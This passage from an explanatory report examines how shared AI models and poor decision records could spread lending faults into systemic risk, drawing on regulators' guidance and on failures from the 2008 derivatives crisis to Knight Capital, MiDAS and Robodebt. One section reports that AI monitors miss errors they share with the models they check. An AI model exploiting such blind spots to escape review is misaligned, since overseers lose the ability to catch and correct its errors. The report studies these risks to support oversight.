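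A second simulation was more favourable to shared models. Thirty firms each hired one of the 60 applicants, so one person's rejection meant a job for someone else. The people who got jobs were happier with them when all firms used one model, because the same applicants received several offers and could choose. People who could send only a few applications were also less disadvantaged. With a shared model, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as one who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

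The firms benefited from accuracy as well as variety. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. A rule that made firms choose varied but weaker models could therefore worsen their decisions. The benefit to applicants may not carry over to credit, because a firm with a vacancy has to hire someone, whereas a bank that refuses 20,000 good borrowers need not lend to 20,000 others.

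### How much agreement is too much

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what independent models would look like and on which models and questions the researcher compares. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and 70% of people who get it wrong choose the same one, while 15% choose each of the others. Two people answering independently would then agree 53.5% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if the wrong answers were equally tempting. Some of the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore reflect tempting wrong answers rather than similar models.

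*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors moved together perfectly. These correlations are weak evidence that the models share a design flaw, because an unexpected event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, including forecasters who have nothing in common, and because some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

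Jo's point makes it harder to explain why models agree, and so to know what would make them disagree. It matters little to an applicant whom every lender has wrongly refused, because she has no loan whether the lenders share a model or were all equally misled by her file.

### What a supervisor can see

A supervisor who inspects one bank's log may find that bank's faults, but to find the combined exposure, the supervisor must also know which banks use which models and data. Kim and colleagues point out that laws such as New York's Local Law 144 require audits of hiring software, but that little research has examined several firms sharing an algorithm. Each of the three lenders could pass an audit with an error rate of 2% without any auditor learning that all three had refused the same 20,000 people.

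The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation report in June 2026 titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In it, the Board also warns that a supplier may change the model inside a product without giving banks adequate notice. An AI agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, and the Board considers it impractical for people to monitor agents in real time as their use grows.

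Banks might use AI to monitor AI decisions, but the monitor can miss errors it shares with the model it checks. When Kim and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. If a bank uses one model to check another's refusals, the check could similarly miss wrong refusals that both models would make.

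Complete logs may also miss a problem that arises between firms. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines behaviour that emerges when agents interact and that nobody could predict by studying one agent alone. In one of its scenarios, trading agents in an electricity market move as a herd and make prices volatile. Each agent's log might still show a reasonable trade. The scenario is invented, and the paper describes research on such risks as just beginning.

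A supervisor could test for combined exposure without waiting for complaints. With the lenders' cooperation, it could run the same 1,000 qualified but fictitious applicants through every lender's system. In the three-lender example, all three would refuse about 20 of the applicants if they shared a model, but almost certainly none if their errors were independent. The supervisor would then need the logs to find out why the lenders had refused the same applicants.

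### Insurance and confidence

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, and each has a 1% chance of making a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the lenders use one model, and a single fault would make them all claim at once, the average is still ten a year, but the insurer can expect 1,000 claims in one year out of every 100, on average, and none in the others. It must hold enough money for that one year or exclude the risk.

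The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from their policies. This fits the argument, although it isn't evidence that poor records were the cause. In the example, the shared model creates the problem, and poor records make it worse because the insurer can't tell which lenders have weak controls or which supplier should repay it after a claim.

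Poor records could make investors lose confidence in sound lenders as well as faulty ones. Suppose investors know that one of ten lenders has a faulty model but cannot find out which. They may demand higher interest from all ten, or stop buying loans from any of them, as many investors did with mortgage securities in 2007. If records let investors test each lender's past decisions, they could avoid only the one with the faulty model.

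But opacity can also keep confidence high. People with weaker agents in Anthropic's trial market thought their deals were fair because they could not see their losses. Borrowers and investors might likewise keep trusting a faulty model for years, then suddenly lose trust after a scandal. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since no market in AI-made loans has yet broken down this way.

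### What financial authorities say

The ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee published *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* in December 2025. It lists opacity among the features of AI that could amplify systemic risk, along with similar models, dependence on a few suppliers, speed and excessive trust. It also treats the difficulty of monitoring complex AI as a problem for both users and authorities.

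The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding. Supervisors can hardly expect firms to report weaknesses in their models that they do not understand.

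Authorities are sometimes more concerned about other risks than about opacity. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and head of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20 governments that advanced AI threatens financial stability through its effect on cybersecurity. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, reports that the letter also discussed leverage, the use of borrowed money to invest.

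The Financial Stability Board groups the main dangers of AI to financial stability under four headings: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyber attacks, and problems with models, data and governance. The June draft describes how opacity makes several of these dangers harder to manage, though opacity has no heading of its own. The draft also warns that customers who don't know what part AI played in a decision may be unable to challenge it. It classes this as a consumer protection issue, so it gives little support to the idea that a missing right of appeal threatens the financial system.

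The Board published its final guidance on 15 October. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Board's warning that less explainable models can undermine transparency, its example of a risk with implications for financial stability. The guidance also asks firms to decide in advance when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that firms should choose more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or consider compensating controls.

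The Board's practices are not binding, and the Board also warns that firms that avoid AI may become worse at detecting cyber threats. Opacity may even be limiting the danger for now. According to the June draft, banks have been more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because they worry about explaining those decisions. The authorities' warnings make the second and third steps of the argument more credible, but they do not show how much opacity adds to the effects of shared models and debt.

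### If debt and correlation do the damage

A sceptic could say that records have little to do with financial crises. Suppose two lenders each hold $100 million of loans. One financed them with $5 million of its own money and the other with $20 million, and both borrowed the rest. If the loans lose 8% of their value, the first lender is insolvent and the second is not. Perfect logs would not have absorbed any of the loss. If many lenders hold similar loans and have borrowed heavily, a large enough fall in the value of those loans will make them fail together, however well they can explain each decision.

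This is a good reason for supervisors to limit debt first, but the size of the loss may also depend on how long a fault lasted. If the whole 8% loss came from a faulty model that approved bad loans at a steady rate over three years, an audit that exposed the fault after one year would have limited the loss to about 2.7%. The lender with $5 million would then have survived, and the lender with $20 million would have survived either way. Auditability therefore matters most where lenders have small reserves and share a model, but it cannot replace larger reserves.

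### If people are no easier to audit

Loan officers' decisions are opaque too. An officer may not know why they distrusted an applicant, and nobody can rerun the officer's decision with a different address. Replacing officers with software could make lending easier to audit if the bank saves its model and each applicant's data, because it could then rerun a decision with only the address changed.

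The more important difference for systemic risk is how much the decision-makers vary. Three hundred loan officers with different prejudices will seldom all refuse the same person. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. Lending isn't a creative task, though, and loan officers have often shared prejudices, as when American banks refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods. Human lenders would therefore wrongly exclude many more than 8 people in a million.

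People also make mistakes more slowly than software. A loan officer who wrongly refuses one applicant a week would take almost a year to make 50 such errors, while software that wrongly refuses 100 a day would take half a day. A yearly inspection that might catch the officer's errors in time would come far too late for the software's.

### If every log has the same flaw

Better logging could also create a shared weakness. If all lenders buy their logging software from one company, a single bug could destroy the evidence at every lender at once. If they send their logs to one central store, a thief needs to break in only once. And if a regulator prescribes a list of fields that omits approvals, no lender's log will show whether anyone approved a payment. The calculation for the three lenders also applies here. If each has a 2% chance of losing its logs in a given year, all three will lose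 them in 8 years out of a million with independent systems, and in 20,000 out of a million with a shared one.

Lenders can record the same minimum set of fields while using different software and keeping their logs in separate systems. A supervisor could then compare their decisions. Records from firms with different interests, such as payment services, would provide a further check. The regulator would still have to revise the list of fields whenever an investigation exposed a gap.

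## What past failures show about untraceable and unchallengeable decisions

Six failures between 2008 and 2019, four in financial markets and two in public benefits, offer a rough test of the argument that poor records can lead, step by step, to a failing market. People have blamed missing records or the lack of a right to challenge decisions for each failure, but each also had other causes.

### Derivatives that nobody could add up

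A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. A credit default swap is a common kind in which the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a particular borrower defaults. Before 2008, banks agreed most of these contracts privately. Each bank had records of its own contracts, but no supervisor had a complete list.

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. Default swaps on Lehman were rumoured to total up to $400 billion, and nobody knew which banks had sold them. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, a company owned by the financial industry, had started a central register of default swaps two years earlier. In October it announced that the register held $72 billion of swaps on Lehman. Many of these cancelled out, because a bank that had sold $10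 million of protection had often bought $9 million from someone else. Sellers paid about $5.2 billion in the end.

The insurer AIG was a more serious case. It had sold default swaps on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities, and many large banks relied on it to pay. The US government lent it $85 billion the day after Lehman failed and eventually committed about $182 billion. AIG had records of its own swaps, and its supervisor could have asked for them. The supervisor later admitted it had not foreseen the extent of the risk.

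These events fit two steps of the argument. Supervisors missed the combined exposure, and lenders who could not tell which banks were safe stopped lending to almost all of them. But the losses came from falling house prices and heavy borrowing. Lehman had about $30 of assets for every dollar of its own money, so a fall of little more than 3% in their value was enough to make it insolvent. Complete records might have calmed the panic about who would bear the losses, but they would not have prevented them.

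In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report all such contracts to trade repositories, central databases that supervisors can search. To add up a bank's exposure, a supervisor also has to recognise its name in those records. Lehman consisted of thousands of companies, which other firms' records might list under several names. In 2012 the G20 endorsed the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies each company uniquely. More than two million companies and other bodies now have one.

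A gap in the new system became obvious in March 2021. Archegos, a private investment firm, had used swaps with several banks to bet heavily on a few shares, and none of the banks knew how much the others had at stake. When the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost more than $10 billion. American rules for reporting this kind of swap took effect only that November. The case is evidence that supervisors can miss a combined exposure, but not that missing one leads to a crisis, because Archegos had also lied to the banks and the wider market kept working.

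### Foreclosure papers that nobody had read

In about half of US states, a lender needs a court's approval to take a borrower's house. To get approval, the lender files a sworn statement from an employee who has checked the records. After house prices collapsed, the companies that collected mortgage payments had far more foreclosures than their staff could check. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, about one a minute. Newspapers called this robo-signing.

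The practice came to light because borrowers challenged their foreclosures. In 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a legal aid group in Maine, questioned Stephan under oath on behalf of one homeowner. Stephan said he did not read the statements before signing them. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other large companies soon halted foreclosures too. An auditor who only checked whether each file had a signed statement would have found nothing wrong.

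Some lenders also could not prove that they owned the loans. Banks had resold mortgages several times and bundled them into securities, often without completing the paperwork for each sale. In January 2011 the highest court in Massachusetts cancelled two foreclosures because the banks could not show that they had held the mortgages when they foreclosed.

Most of the borrowers had missed payments, so a proper check would often have led to the same result. Robo-signing can't have caused the housing crisis, because companies turned to it when foreclosures surged, but it did prolong the disruption. Foreclosures stalled for months, and people who had bought foreclosed houses had reason to wonder whether the seller had owned them.

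In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money went to relief for borrowers, such as lower loan balances. About $1.5 billion was for people who had lost their homes, and those who filed claims received roughly $1,480 each. The servicers also had to make sure employees checked the facts they swore to, and to give each struggling borrower a single person to contact.

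Regulators had separately ordered independent consultants to review individual foreclosures and identify the people harmed by errors. The reviews were so slow that in January 2013 the regulators ended them for most of the companies, by which time the consultants had cost more than $1 billion. The regulators instead paid 4.2 million borrowers by broad category, without establishing which of them had been harmed. As a result, someone who had wrongly lost a house could receive too little, while others received money for errors that had never happened.

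### Five months to explain twenty minutes

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated jointly. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes a day on which investors were already nervous and prices were falling. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

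The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would try to sell about 900. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume. If the volume rose to 30,000, the program would try to sell 2,700, even though there were no more buyers than before. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and others while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

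At 2:45 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the E-Mini began to recover. Share prices took longer to recover. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had shut off their systems, partly because they suspected the prices they saw were errors. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades.

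Regulators had logs from many exchanges and brokers but struggled to combine them. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) explains that staff could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different logs in the right sequence. The logs generally identified the broker behind an order but not the customer. Staff took nearly five months to build a picture of the share market from four exchanges' data, more than 5.3 billion records, and it covered an estimated 90% of the day's activity. The CFTC, which needed only the order book for the E-Mini, had finished a detailed analysis by early July.

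This comparison is good evidence that scattered logs delay an explanation. Until the work on shares was complete, nobody could say that buyers had disappeared from the futures market before the share market. But the logs did not cause the crash or make it last longer, since a five-second pause was enough to turn the futures price around. Regulators also did not need the full explanation to act, and they soon began testing automatic pauses for individual shares. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, these pauses were later replaced by limits that block trades more than 5% away from recent prices for the largest shares and more than 10% away for most others.

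Even a complete log may not reveal a culprit. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of manipulating the E-Mini and contributing to the conditions behind the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about demand. His spoofing orders were in the order book that CFTC staff had analysed in 2010, yet the official report did not mention them. The case began with a whistleblower, according to the whistleblower's law firm, Hagens Berman. Researchers still disagree about how much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash.

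### The price of one log for a whole market

In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows every order for US shares and share options from creation to execution or cancellation. An SEC official told Markets Media that the agency had largely prepared the proposal by the time of the Flash Crash, though the crash plainly strengthened the case for the database, and people often describe it as a response to the crash.

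The exchanges did not report the database fully operational until July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the database's cost with the original estimate.

| | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate in 2016 | $55.8 million |
| Original budget for 2025 | Over $248 million |
| Budget for 2026 | About $156 million |

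Much of the increase came from growth in trading activity. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the database took in 154 trillion in 2024. Spread over that many records, the original 2025 budget would have come to less than half the planned cost per record. The operators of a market-wide log therefore cannot fully control its cost, because traders decide how many orders to send.

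Other critics worry more about privacy than cost. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, SEC commissioner Peirce objects that the government is monitoring every investor's trades without suspecting them of anything, and worries that an official with access could use the database against a personal or political enemy. The SEC had already stopped requiring names, addresses and similar details before this April 2026 statement, but the records still carry codes linked to individual traders. Leaving out the details protects investors but reopens part of the gap the database was meant to close, because investigators have to go back to an older system of asking brokers who placed an order, which in 2012 could take days or weeks.

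The advocacy group Better Markets defends the database. Its *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) cites a 2022 case in which SEC staff used the database to uncover an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. Front-running is trading on advance knowledge of another investor's large orders. The scheme depended on repeatedly trading just before one large investor did, a pattern that would have been very slow to find in separate logs that did not identify customers.

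In July 2025 a federal court struck down the way the SEC had divided the database's costs, but delayed the effect of its ruling (Bloomberg Government, *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win*, 2025). The SEC then cut costs, partly by keeping data for less time. On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the database from the exchanges and paying for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information. *Letting The CAT In* (2026), a note by the law firm Katten, points out that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, so investors would probably still pay in the end. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

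### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, shows that a record may help little if nothing stops the software. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight was installing new trading code on eight servers in late July 2012, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

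Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received customers' orders with the reused signal and kept sending out smaller orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

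From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second. A program that enforced the limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss, even if nobody knew the cause.

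The day after the failure, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that the trouble came from installing trading software and put the loss at about $440 million. Knight had enough evidence to explain the failure but was still almost ruined. Investors rescued it with $400 million in return for most of the company, and it merged with another firm in 2013. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule that required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders.

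The counterexample is not perfect, because better traceability would have helped during the 45 minutes. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* reports that staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the fault. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. They needed a log that identified the faulty server within seconds, and one that outsiders could examine months later would not have reduced the loss.

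Knight's owners bore most of the damage. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices and others better ones. But the market kept working. FindKnowDo's *Chairman Schapiro Statement on Knight Capital Group Trading Issue* reports that Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, partly credited this to the automatic pauses and clearer rules on cancelling trades introduced after the Flash Crash.

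### Fraud by default in Michigan

Faults in public benefits systems can last much longer, because the people they harm have little money and often do not know why an agency is pursuing them. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. If the income a person reported differed from what their employer reported, MiDAS sent them a questionnaire. If they did not reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Many never saw the questionnaire, which went to their online accounts.

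MiDAS also created some of the differences itself, because it sometimes divided a person's earnings for a three-month period evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of such a period, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which they truthfully reported no income. The penalty for fraud was up to four times the disputed benefits. A person wrongly accused of taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

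The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after lawsuits and complaints. It first reviewed 22,427 of these findings and reversed 93%. Its full review covered 62,784 cases.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 false findings of fraud in less than two years. Employee involvement was a poor safeguard, since almost half of the findings in cases that employees handled were also wrong. The table doesn't prove that their involvement halved the error rate, because those cases may have been different from the start.

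The agency's files revealed the errors once someone reviewed them. The people affected had lacked a notice that reached them, an explanation they could answer, and an employee who had to read the answer. The state had also cut the agency's staff when it introduced the software, which left fewer people to notice the fault or take calls. Michigan refunded about $21 million and reduced its penalties in 2017. In 2022 its Supreme Court let victims seek damages from the state, which agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

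### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a much larger scale. From 2015 its government compared the fortnightly income people had reported to the welfare agency with the yearly total held by the tax office. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain why, the system divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. For example, a student might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits while earning nothing. From the yearly total of A$26,000, the system would assume an income of A$1,000 every fortnight and demand some of the benefits back.

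The agency expected people to find payslips, sometimes several years old, to disprove the debt. It had once used its own powers to get such records from employers, but that took staff time, and the government had introduced the scheme to save money.

Some people challenged their debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove that a person owed money. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people could not rely on the ruling. The agency cancelled or recalculated individual debts but kept using the method. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded in a woman's court case that her debt was unlawful.

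The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that government lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal to ministers did not mention that the scheme would use averages or that the law might have to change.

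Better logs would have done little about that. Officials could read both the legal advice and the tribunal's decisions, but nobody had a duty to apply one person's successful appeal to everyone else. The Post Office also continued its Horizon prosecutions for years while people inside it had evidence that the system was faulty. In both cases, a record open to outsiders might have ended the harm sooner, because it would have been harder to ignore.

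The Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024 and revived a council that looks for recurring problems in government decisions. The victims received their money back and A$112 million in compensation under a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the Commission's evidence strengthened the victims' case. That is about A$1,100 each if all 433,000 people shared it equally.

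### Sorting the cases

A case supports the whole argument only if it shows that poor records or the lack of a right to challenge decisions helped to stop a market or institution from working.

| Case | Does it support the argument? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives in 2008 | Yes | Hidden exposures fed a panic that cut off credit, although debt and falling house prices caused the losses |
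| Robo-signing | In part | False papers stalled foreclosures, but only after the housing market had already failed |
| Flash Crash | In part | Scattered logs delayed the explanation but did not cause or prolong the crash |
| MiDAS | In part | Without proper notice, one fault harmed tens of thousands, but the benefits system kept running |
| Robodebt | In part | Unpublished appeals let the fault continue, but officials had been warned and the benefits system kept running |
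| Knight Capital | No | The firm had warnings and soon found the cause, but had nothing to stop the orders |

The evidence best supports the claim that a fault lasts longer when people cannot challenge it effectively. The claim that such a fault then spreads until a market fails has the weakest support. Its only example is the 2008 financial crisis, and heavy debt might have been enough to cause a crisis then even if every contract had been on a public list.

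These are also famous cases, chosen because something went badly wrong. They cannot show how many firms with equally poor records never had a crisis, or how many faults good records exposed early. A fairer test would compare the number of failures at similar firms with good and poor logs.

All six cases predate today's AI agents. The software followed fixed rules, such as dividing by 26 or selling 9% of the volume, so once investigators found the rule, they could state exactly what was wrong with it. An agent built on a language model may have no such rule to find. It could also place orders about as fast as Knight's router and make mistakes that look as plausible as those in a Robodebt letter. A firm would therefore need both a limit that stops the agent automatically and a log that investigators can use to explain what it did.
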